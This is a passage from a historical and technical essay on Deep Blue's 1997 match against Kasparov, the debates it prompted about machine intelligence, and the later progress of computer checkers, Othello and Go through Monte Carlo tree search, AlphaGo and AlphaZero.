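Kasparov could not see how a machine that found Be4 could also miss the draw, and he hinted that a person had helped. Asked about it after the third game, he brought up the goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand against England in 1986 and attributed to "the hand of God". Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov later demanded that the arbiter seal the computer's logs. IBM refused to hand them over during the match. Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine* that Benjamin defended the refusal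 by saying that nobody asks a human player to reveal his analysis halfway through. The company gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match, and he complained that they listed the lines the machine had considered but not why it had chosen one.

Deep Blue's play has a good explanation that involves no cheating. Schaeffer and Plaat, who both wrote game-playing programs, point out that everything Deep Blue needed to choose Be4 lay within its search depth, while the drawing line ran slightly beyond it. The later test on the same position fits this, since even a much smaller version of the machine searched some lines to about 30 plies or more. The drawing line included quiet moves, which trigger fewer search extensions than checks and captures. According to Chabris, the appeals committee and almost all independent observers also found the accusation groundless.

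Kasparov's other complaints are stronger. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the host, so it paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial, although he had not objected to this in 1996, when he won. The rules also let IBM's staff change the program between games, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports IBM's statement that people intervened only then, to fix bugs. Most importantly, Kasparov knew little about the machine. DeCoste (1997), in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, had already criticised the team for publishing so few games and suggested giving him hundreds to study. The full 1997 machine never played a serious game against anyone else, while Kasparov's games were available for anyone to study. He admitted in his essay that he had accepted these terms. He had also prepared badly, assuming that Deep Blue would play like a commercial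 program.

### The end of the match

Kasparov had the better of the next three games but drew all three. In the fourth he missed at least one win. In the fifth Deep Blue let his pawn advance, attacked his king and forced a draw by perpetual check. Observers thought Kasparov seemed worn down.

The last game took about an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, an opening he had hardly ever played as Black, and on his seventh move he pushed a pawn to h6, which allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. He resigned after 19 moves and told reporters, "I lost my fighting spirit" (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*).

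Accounts differ on why Kasparov played the move. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves, and Chabris reports that Kasparov's spokesman later confirmed this. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Kasparov knew about the sacrifice and gambled that it was not in Deep Blue's opening book and that the machine would retreat the knight instead. Hsu also thinks it was a gamble. Just before the match, someone had published an analysis in which a human player beat a computer from this position, and afterwards an international master beat all the commercial programs from it. These programs took the first chance to win back a pawn, lost the attack and lost the game. The gamble seems at least as likely as the mistake, since it would have worked against any other computer of the day.

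Kasparov lost because of how Deep Blue scored king safety. After sacrificing a knight for a pawn, Deep Blue was two points down by the usual count. Its evaluation gave about three points for the danger to Kasparov's king, so it scored itself a point ahead and kept attacking. Hsu believed that even the 1996 version would have lost from that position. The sacrifice was standard opening theory, but Deep Blue still had to play the attack well, and its new evaluation weights led it to do so.

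A one-point win over six games is weak evidence of which side was stronger. If the games were typical, the margin of error on Deep Blue's 58 percent score is about 27 percentage points, so the machine could have been more than 100 rating points weaker than Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. Hsu offers some independent evidence. The 24-chip version scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s, and he puts its strength above 2700. The full machine was about five times as fast. At the team's planning figure of 200 points for ten times the speed, that adds about 140 points, for a rating a little over 2840, about Kasparov's level. The test opponents worked for IBM and played in private, so the estimate deserves some caution, but it suggests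 that the match result was not just luck.

### How far "brute force" fits

IBM's history of Deep Blue credits "brute force computing power", and DeCoste used the same label when he doubted, before the rematch, that the method would beat Kasparov. The label fits in its usual sense, because Deep Blue searched essentially every legal move to about 12 plies. The team wanted "insurance" against simple mistakes and did not trust the pruning methods that other programs had begun to use, such as the null move. There were small exceptions. The 1997 chip could skip some irrelevant moves in the last plies before quiescence search, and a "no progress" rule dropped lines that a player could have reached sooner by another route.

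On top of this base, Deep Blue's search was increasingly selective. Campbell and colleagues wanted it to be "highly non-uniform", because strong players calculate some lines further than any uniform search could reach. Deep Thought's loss to the international master Mike Valvo in a correspondence game had convinced them of this. Hsu and colleagues dated the end of "pure brute force" to 1987, when ChipTest won with singular extensions. Newell and Simon had favoured programs that saved effort by ignoring most moves, whereas Deep Blue used its spare effort to search a few lines more deeply.

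Speed explains only part of the improvement between the matches. The new machine was about twice as fast, which adds 60 Elo points at 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. Going from a 4–2 loss to a 3.5–2.5 win implies a gain of about 180 points by the Elo formula. That estimate is very rough because there were so few games and Kasparov was in poor spirits, so how the team spent its time is better evidence. After 1996 the team members judged that Deep Blue searched well enough and put the vast majority of their effort into the evaluation function. The parallel search code was inefficient, but they left it almost untouched. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, adding perhaps 60 to 120 points.

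A hardware bug in early 1997 allowed a cleaner test of how much that chess knowledge helped. It held a single chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The slowed chip won all ten games it played against two of the best commercial programs, which greater speed cannot explain. Over 40 games, some of them on the 24-chip machine, the team's chips scored 95 percent. Hsu warned against inferring a rating from these results because the chips kept exploiting the same few positional weaknesses.

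Deep Blue could use some of its chess knowledge only because of its computing power. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position, and an ordinary program that checked 8,000 features would have searched far too slowly to compete. Hsu's circuits did the work in parallel, so a complicated feature took no more time than a simple one. However, the team could not add new features to a finished chip.

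## Why beating the champion did not produce general intelligence

Deep Blue's circuits held thousands of pieces of chess knowledge, none of it useful outside chess. Many people had expected a machine that could beat the champion to have broader abilities. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that chess programs would never be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Kasparov held a similar view. Hoekenga quotes him saying in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible.

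Hofstadter and Kasparov both assumed, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had in 1958, that only a broadly capable mind could play great chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two Deep Blue matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction. He pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce an excellent next move and could not answer even simple questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

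Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about a deeper point. Kasparov won the 1996 match by stepping back from the game, working out what kind of player he was facing and steering play towards its weaknesses. Deep Blue could not do this, and in 1997 its programmers still had to do it on the machine's behalf.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said after the 1996 match, in a New York Times story that ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He no longer ranked chess with music and literature, which he said required a soul. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his later reaction to Deep Blue's good chess as "so what?", because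 it explained nothing about how people play. Much later, in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat among the first of the supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached. In 1996 he had taken Deep Blue's play as evidence about chess, but by then he saw its victory as evidence of where machines were heading.

### What makes a task searchable

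Full-width search succeeded at chess because the game has five properties that few other tasks combine:

1. The rules are exact and complete, so a program can work out the position after any series of moves without error. If it predicted each step with only 95 percent reliability, it would get a 12-ply line right about 54 percent of the time.
2. Both players can see everything, so the search starts from one known position. A poker program does not know the opponent's cards, and it also has to consider what its own bets give away.
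3. There are few legal moves, about 35 in a typical position. In Go a player can have up to 361.
4. The result is unambiguous. Deep Blue's team could test a change by playing games and counting the points.
5. A cheap score exists, and it becomes more reliable as the search goes deeper.

Deeper search does not always make a score more reliable. Suppose all 35 of a player's moves lose, and the scoring rule mistakes a losing position for a winning one 1 percent of the time. If those mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one move looks like a win is 1 − 0.99^35, or about 30 percent. Minimax picks the highest score, so it selects these mistakes, and they can build up as the search deepens. *Computer Chess*, in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, calls evaluation functions that behave like this "pathological". Chess mostly avoids the problem because neighbouring positions share nearly all their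 pieces, so the score tends to be wrong by similar amounts in all of them, and a lost queen soon shows up in the count. Belle gained about 200 rating points per ply, which is good evidence that depth helped.

Brute-force search requires these properties, but other methods can do without some of them. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that poker programs were already doing better and better against strong players, despite the hidden cards.

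### The machine part by part

Each of Deep Blue's main parts could contribute something to another task, but the contribution varied a great deal.

| Part | What another task could reuse | What people would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Move generator | Almost nothing, since the circuits matched 64 squares and the moves of chess pieces | An exact list of possible actions, and new circuits or slower software |
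| Evaluation features | The technique of adjusting weights to match experts' choices | New features and many examples of good decisions |
| Opening books | The idea of favouring choices that experts made often and successfully | Records of many experts facing the same situation, with the results |
| Endgame databases | The technique of working backwards from finished positions | Definite end states, few enough to store |
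| Parallel search | Much of the scheme for sharing out a branching search among processors | A problem that branches and can be split up |
| Alpha-beta | All of it, in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss | Exact rules and a numerical score |
| The IBM computer | All of it | New software |

Alpha-beta, which looks like the most general of the search techniques, relies on an opponent whose replies refute moves. A railway planning its timetable has no such opponent. Programmers use related methods for timetabling, which discard a partial plan once it can't beat the best complete plan found so far, but they have to work out for each problem how to recognize such plans.

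Before the rematch, the team put most of its effort into the evaluation function, the part of Deep Blue that transferred least to other problems. Even checkers, which uses the same board, would have needed different features. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had far more knowledge relative to the size of its subject than typical AI applications had. Building a similar machine for another subject would have meant collecting a similar amount of knowledge from scratch.

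The parts of Deep Blue that other tasks could use were mostly already available. Alpha-beta had been in print since 1958, and IBM sold the computer commercially. A few years before the match, Dr. Dobb's predicted that a win would mean "not much" for other areas of AI. The magazine thought the brute-force approach might help someone build a machine for checkers or Go but would not extend to robotics or expert systems.

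### Drafting a sick-leave policy by search

In his 1957 speech, Simon called drafting a sick-leave policy an ill-structured problem because its essential variables are words. Deep Blue's method would fail on this problem in several ways, and faster hardware would fix only some of these failures.

Brute-force search first needs a list of legal moves. A 500-word sick-leave policy drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2,000 forms, far more than Shannon's estimate of 10^120 possible chess games, and almost all of them would be gibberish. A manager could limit the policy to eight clauses, such as the number of paid days and when an employee needs a doctor's note, with five options for each, which leaves 5^8 = 390,625 policies. Deep Blue, at its average match speed of 126 million positions per second, could search that many positions in about three thousandths of a second. But the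 manager would already have done much of the drafting by choosing the clauses and options.

Next the program has to work out how employees could respond to the policy, but no rulebook lists their options. Minimax also assumes that the other side always chooses the most damaging reply. Here, every employee would claim every paid day while healthy, come to work while infectious and then resign. All the policies would look terrible, so the search would have little basis for choosing among them.

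Better forecasts of how people behave might fix that, but the program would still have to score the outcomes. It could add up the cost of the paid days, but it would also need a way to weigh that cost against a nurse who feels cheated or a flu outbreak in the office, and people in the same company would disagree about the weights. Chess programmers could correct their weights by looking at who won, but a sick-leave policy has no clear win or loss, and a company might get one trial a year, in which much else would change too. Looking further ahead doesn't help either, since a forecast for five years from now is usually less reliable than one for next year.

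The method therefore fails at the scoring step, and faster computers cannot fix that. Once the manager has cut the policy down to 390,625 versions, a computer can easily search them all, and one a million times as fast would pick the same version. Language models can now draft a reasonable sick-leave policy in seconds, but they learned to do so from enormous amounts of human writing.

### What happened to the technology

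IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and never granted Kasparov a rematch. Kasparov wrote that the company had the publicity it wanted. Hoekenga reports IBM's estimate that its campaign had produced more than three billion "impressions", or instances of a person seeing or hearing about Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu moved to financial modelling and data mining, and Hsu and Hoane soon left the company.

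Deep Blue's general-purpose host computer had a longer future than its chess chips. Hoekenga writes that the host's family, the RS/6000 SP, led to machines for biology, weather forecasting, climate modelling and finance. IBM's top system in 2007, Blue Gene/L, was 4,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used it to model nuclear explosions. Chess may have taught IBM's engineers something about running many processors at once. But the company was already selling RS/6000 SP computers and would probably have built their successors without Deep Blue.

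A rival chess project at MIT left a clearer legacy. Charles Leiserson's group was developing Cilk, a language for programming parallel computers, and built a chess program called Star Socrates partly to test it. Chess was a demanding test because, as IBM's team also found, the search is hard to divide evenly among processors. Scientists later used Cilk for linear algebra and biological modelling, which was possible because its designers had meant it to be general. The chess program did not carry over to other tasks. After Deep Blue's win, Leiserson found it nearly impossible to get sponsors, and his chess team broke up.

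### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had learned a great deal about heredity by breeding fruit flies, because they are small and reproduce quickly, and chess was supposed to play the same part in the study of thought. But in the preface to a 1990 book on computer chess, Ken Thompson, who had built Belle, hoped that Go might succeed as AI's fruit fly "where chess has failed" (Thompson, 1990).

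John McCarthy made the best-known complaint a month after Kasparov's defeat, in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review for *Science*. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists after 1910 had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing. "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought that needing millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach champion-level chess showed how little anyone understood about intelligence.

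McCarthy named three human methods that programmers had dropped because speed could replace them. People consider only promising moves. They also reason by analogy, so if a move has failed in one position, they don't spend time on it in a similar one unless something relevant has changed. Finally, they divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each part before considering how the parts interact.

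To show why the last of these mattered, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as normal chess because they would divide the board into parts. If four sets of pieces filled the board, a position might have about 140 legal moves. An ideally pruned 12-ply search would then take 4^6 = 4,096 times as long as on a normal board. In the time Deep Blue would need to search 12 plies on a normal board, it would reach only eight or nine on this one. A program that looked at the whole board would spend most of that time combining moves on one side with unrelated moves on the other.

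McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, to force programmers to find better ideas. Stockfish 8 later showed he was right that champion-level chess needed far less computing than Deep Blue used. But the kind of tournament programmers he criticised achieved this. They brought back a safer form of pruning unpromising moves, but did not get their programs to divide the board into parts as people do. Competition therefore produced more science than McCarthy expected, though little of it was about human thought.

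Donald Michie, who had shared McCarthy's bet against David Levy, also used chess to study intelligence. He and his colleagues worked on endgame programs whose reasoning people could follow. His main worry about brute force was that it gives answers nobody can check, which does little harm in a game but could be dangerous in the control room of a power station. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott, however, thought a record of Deep Blue's calculations was "perfectly intelligible to chess masters". Both were partly right, because a grandmaster can follow the lines of play but not the reasons behind the score at the end of each one, which was Kasparov's complaint about the printouts.

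### Did Deep Blue think?

The philosopher John Searle argued in The New York Review of Books in 1999 that Deep Blue had not even played chess, and that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers. He imagined a man who doesn't know chess locked in a room with a rulebook. People pass the man symbols he can't interpret, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and if the rulebook is good enough he wins. He still understands nothing about chess, and Searle argued that a computer running the same rules understands nothing either.

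Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle was reviewing, replied in The New York Review of Books that the man in Searle's thought experiment is only one part of a larger system, and that the system can understand even if the man doesn't, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answered that the system has no more way than the man to get from symbols to their meanings. Whoever is right, Searle's argument doesn't explain why Deep Blue was limited to chess, because it applies to every symbol-manipulating program, including one that could hold a conversation and run a company. Searle could accept that such a program had general ability and still deny that it understood anything.

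Simon disagreed with Searle. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," he told the New York Times after the 1996 match. He described human thought as a great capacity for recognition combined with selective search, and he believed that Deep Blue had some of both, though in different proportions than people. He admitted that in 1957 he had not foreseen computers matching people through brute force. His comparison overstates the similarity in one respect, because a grandmaster ignores most moves without examining them and Deep Blue did not. Its search extensions fit Simon's description better.

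After the 1997 match, Simon and Munakata argued that knowledge accounted for most of Deep Blue's improvement over the previous year. They expected that in harder fields, recognising familiar situations would gradually replace brute-force search. People could not write all the necessary patterns by hand, so machines would have to learn them. This was a better forecast than the one from 1957. In making it, they tacitly admitted that Deep Blue, whose knowledge came mostly from its programmers, was a poor model for later AI.

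McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, gave the simplest reason for calling the machine unintelligent, which is that it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards. He rejected the more popular reason, that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any successful explanation of intelligence will break it down into small, unintelligent steps, and that a brain's neurons would look just as blind. He used Hofstadter's comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, writing that to say Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

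The columnist Charles Krauthammer saw the match as a warning and titled his article "Be Afraid". He and several others suggested that Deep Blue had passed a version of the Turing test, since Kasparov had suspected human intervention in the second game. But in Alan Turing's test the judge may ask anything, and Kasparov could communicate with Deep Blue only through chess moves. Davis's question about the bishop would have exposed it as a machine immediately.

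Kasparov's views changed over the years. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* he wrote that he first glimpsed artificial intelligence in the opening game of the 1996 match, when Deep Blue offered a pawn in a way he considered "wonderful and extremely human". By 2010 he was writing that the machine was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is. He also denied that excellence at chess is a sign of general intelligence in people. This undid his 1989 argument, because if playing great chess doesn't imply wide ability in a person, there is little reason to think it does in a machine.

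### Moravec's paradox

During the match, a member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, typed his moves into a terminal and moved the pieces for Deep Blue. A child can easily see a chessboard and lift a knight, but Deep Blue didn't have to do either. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed this pattern years earlier, and it is now called Moravec's paradox. Computers can easily do some tasks that people find hard, such as chess and logic, yet have great difficulty with seeing and walking, which people find easy.

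In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec contrasts two kinds of early AI program. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. When researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec judged them much worse than a six-month-old baby.

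Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so our brains do an enormous amount of computation for both without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. People do it slowly and consciously, and it feels difficult even when it takes little computation. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec wrote that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by imitating only the conscious surface of thought.

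Moravec nevertheless saw Deep Blue as a promising sign. He estimated the whole brain's computation by scaling up from his estimate for the retina. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) put Deep Blue's specialised power at about 3 percent of the brain's. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3 percent efficiency, and took the match as support for his estimate of the brain's computation. This reasoning is weak because the 3 percent figure depends on the chess software of 1997. Stockfish plays at the same level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computation, so by the same reasoning, Kasparov's brain would have been less efficient by the same factor.

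Moravec also predicted that machines would begin to match people at everyday skills as ordinary computers overtook Deep Blue, and this prediction was more accurate. In 2006 David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, told Hoekenga that no machine came close to people at recognising something like a hand, and that vision would be a problem for decades. Friedel (2026) reports in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that in August 2026 Kasparov still gave recognising a face as an example of what is hard for machines. But in the comments below the article, Friedel described sending ChatGPT a photograph of an upside-down plastic cup, which it identified instantly. That required faster computers, as Moravec had said, but also learning methods and large collections of images, neither of which came from Deep Blue.

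## Checkers, Othello and Go: where the same method worked and where it failed

Alpha-beta search works in any two-player game with exact rules and a numerical score, so programmers could try Deep Blue's method on other games. During the 1990s it produced programs that played checkers and Othello better than any person, but it failed at Go. The programs that eventually beat Go champions combined a different kind of search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

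### Chinook and checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Checkers has far fewer positions than chess, and a player who can capture must do so, which often leaves only one legal move. By 1992 Chinook searched to an average minimum depth of 19 plies, about seven more than Deep Blue later reached at chess.

The world champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost no more than five games in four decades. Chinook earned a title match by coming second to him in the 1990 United States championship, but the checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley resigned the title and agreed to play Chinook anyway, and the federations hastily created a man-machine championship. Tinsley won the first match, in London in 1992, by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

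Tinsley and Chinook met again in Boston in August 1994. After six draws Tinsley withdrew because of illness and the title passed to Chinook, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Doctors diagnosed cancer within days, and he died the following April. Chinook won a world championship three years before Deep Blue's victory, but it never beat Tinsley in a match. It kept the title by drawing a match with Don Lafferty, with one win each and 18 draws.

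By then faster computers were no longer helping Chinook much. Its developers concluded that further gains would have to come from better checkers knowledge. They set the weights in the evaluation function by hand, because every automatic method they had tried did worse.

They then set out to replace the estimates with certainty. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They had "weakly" solved the game, which means that they had a strategy guaranteeing the draw from the starting position, but not the correct result for every possible position. The proof worked from both ends of the game:

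1. Starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time, the team computed the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all.
2. A manager program, working forwards from the start of the game, picked out positions whose results the proof still needed.
3. Other programs searched those positions until the lines that mattered ran into the table of known results.

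The forward search covered roughly 10^14 of the 5 × 10^20 possible checkers positions, or about one in five million. The proof could skip most of the others, much as alpha-beta search does.

The team took seven years, up to 1996, to compute the table for eight or fewer pieces, but in 2001 the same computation took a month. Schaeffer and colleagues still expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time, because the number of positions in checkers is only about the square root of the number in chess.

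### Logistello and Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0.

Logistello ran on an ordinary PC. *Frequently asked questions about the match* gives its speed as about 160,000 positions per second, the same as Belle's in 1980, and the number of legal moves in a typical Othello position as about ten. At that number of moves, perfectly ordered alpha-beta needs about 2 million positions to search 12 plies, compared with 3.7 billion in chess. The smaller tree reduced the number of positions by a factor of about 1,800, which is more than Deep Blue's speed advantage over Logistello of about 800 times.

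Deep Blue's team had a grandmaster to advise it, but Buro, who wrote Logistello, was by his own account a lousy Othello player. As Buro (2002) explains in *Logistello*, the program scores a position by adding up values for parts of the board, such as rows, diagonals and corners. Each part has a table with a value for every possible arrangement of its squares. A row of eight squares, each black, white or empty, has 3^8 = 6,561 arrangements. Buro chose the parts and used linear regression, a statistical method, to find the values that best fitted about 17 million training positions. Automatic tuning had failed for Chinook, so whether it works probably depends on the game and the amount of data.

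In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a modified version of the program Edax to prove that Othello too is a draw. Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, and the proof searched 1.5 × 10^18 of them. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years, so Takizawa used a company supercomputer. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next great game to be solved, but that faster computers alone might not be enough.

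### Why the method failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more territory wins. After one move by each player there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. A player has about 200 legal moves per turn on average.

A Go position has about 200 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so the search tree grows much faster. According to the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to search Go to 14 plies, even with pruning. In the three minutes that Deep Blue spent on a chess move, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would reach about eight plies in Go.

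But the size of the tree can't fully explain why Go programs were weak, because Belle played chess like a master while searching about eight plies. Go programs were also weak on 9-by-9 boards until 2006, even though a board that size allows at most 81 legal moves per turn, and fewer as it fills up.

The bigger problem was that nobody had a quick, reliable way to score a Go position. In chess, counting pieces gives a useful estimate. Hans Berliner told The New York Times that losing a single pawn can decide a chess game between world-class players, but that a Go player can lose a battle at the edge of the board and go on to win elsewhere. Counting territory doesn't help much either, because one stone can lead to the capture of a large enclosure, and a stone's effect may not show for hundreds of moves. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review, the best scoring rules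 judged positions at the level of a beginner. Searching deeper with such a rule mostly produces more bad estimates.

David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His Type B program, The Many Faces of Go, recognised about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and considered only five or ten moves in each position. It had the same difficulty as Botvinnik's chess project. Strong players can see whether a group of stones is safe but find it very hard to write down how they know.

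The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told a newspaper reporter, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". In a 2016 column reprinted by Deccan Herald, the reporter wrote that this had been the prevailing wisdom. A Taiwanese foundation's offer of $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion expired in 2000 with nobody close to winning it.

Hut's forecast was reasonable if Go programs could improve only through faster alpha-beta search or better handwritten rules. The 1997 article went further, saying that a computer Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. People had once said the same about chess.

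### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Go programmers found a way to judge positions without a scoring rule. The program plays many partly random games from a position to the end and counts how many it wins. The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, so programmers don't have to specify what a good position looks like.

Monte Carlo tree search combines these random games with a tree that grows unevenly, adding most of its positions where the results look best. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

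1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, at each position choosing the move with the highest score under a formula given below.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. **Simulation.** It plays a quick, partly random game from the new position to the end.
4. **Backpropagation.** It goes back up the path it took and updates the number of visits and wins for each position along it.

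The usual selection formula is called UCT, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced it in 2006. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives it, for a move j, as

UCT(j) = w_j / n_j + C √(ln n / n_j)

Here n_j is the number of times the program has tried the move, w_j is the number of those games it won, and n is the number of times it has visited the position it is choosing from. The fraction w_j / n_j is the move's win rate so far. The other term is a bonus for moves the program has seldom tried, and the constant C controls the size of the bonus.

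Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and C is √2, the default that *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) uses:

| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| B | 25 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 1.76 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because five games are too few to judge it. C's bonus shrinks as the program tries it more, and if C keeps winning 40 percent of its games, B overtakes it after 15 more tries. Moves that do well get most of the tries, but unlike the old plausible-move generators, the program never drops a move for good.

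If C is large enough, the estimates eventually settle on the minimax values, though this can take a very long time. If only one of the opponent's 200 replies refutes a move, that move wins most of its random games, and its average stays high until the search has found the refutation and returned to it many times. Alpha-beta rejects the move as soon as it finds the refutation.

By 2012 programs using Monte Carlo tree search had reached strong amateur level on the full board and professional level on the 9-by-9 board. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that after 2006 programmers could use extra processors effectively again, because many processors can easily share a UCT search. Thompson and colleagues found that since 1990 a tenfold increase in computing power has been associated with a gain of 246 rating points in Go, almost the same as the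 242 in chess. But computing power explains only 49 percent of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88 percent in chess. One likely reason is that progress in Go depended more on a few new ideas.

### AlphaGo

The next of those ideas was to let neural networks guide the search. A neural network is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the formula's outputs are good. DeepMind, a London company Google bought in 2014, built two neural networks into its program AlphaGo, as Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes. The policy network suggests likely moves, so the search spends its time on a few of the 200. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search needn't follow every line to the end of the game.

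The policy network does the job that Shannon gave to his move-screening function, but it learned to do it from hundreds of thousands of games between skilled players. Its rating of a move raises or lowers the exploration bonus without removing the move from the search, so a strong move that it rates too low gets fewer visits but can still be chosen.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. This was less than nineteen years after Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

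Google called AlphaGo's search "much more human-like" because Deep Blue had examined thousands of times as many positions. Andy Okun, who reported from a match in China in 2017, gives AlphaGo's speed against Lee as 100,000 positions per second, which is about a thousandth of Deep Blue's.

AlphaGo did several million times as much computing on each position as Deep Blue, if Thompson and colleagues are right that it used about 7,500 times as much computing power. They count each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 processors, which makes about 36,000, or 75 times Deep Blue's 480. They then multiply by 100 because chips had improved by roughly that factor in the meantime.

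The estimate of 7,500 could be far too low or far too high. Some of AlphaGo's chips were tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for neural networks. Each contains about 65,000 multiplying circuits, so counting one as 16 processors may be much too low. But Deep Blue's processors were chess circuits that each did the work of a much faster general-purpose computer, and the estimate doesn't account for that either. The size of AlphaGo's machine is also uncertain. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, figures from a paper DeepMind published before the match. With those figures, the same arithmetic gives about 4,600.

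The computation needed also fell quickly. Okun reports that the version of AlphaGo that played Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in 2017 used a tenth as much and ran on a single machine. DeepMind had trained its networks on games that earlier versions played against themselves.

### AlphaZero

Late in 2017 DeepMind went further with AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It starts with a network that plays at random and improves it in a loop:

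1. The network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search uses those suggestions to look ahead, and its choice of move is usually better than the network's own.
3. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way and records the search's choices and the results.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the results.
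5. The improved network makes the next round of searching stronger, and the loop repeats.

DeepMind ran this loop for chess for nine hours, using about 5,000 TPUs to generate 44 million games. AlphaZero then played Stockfish 8, the leading conventional engine. In the match that DeepMind published in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

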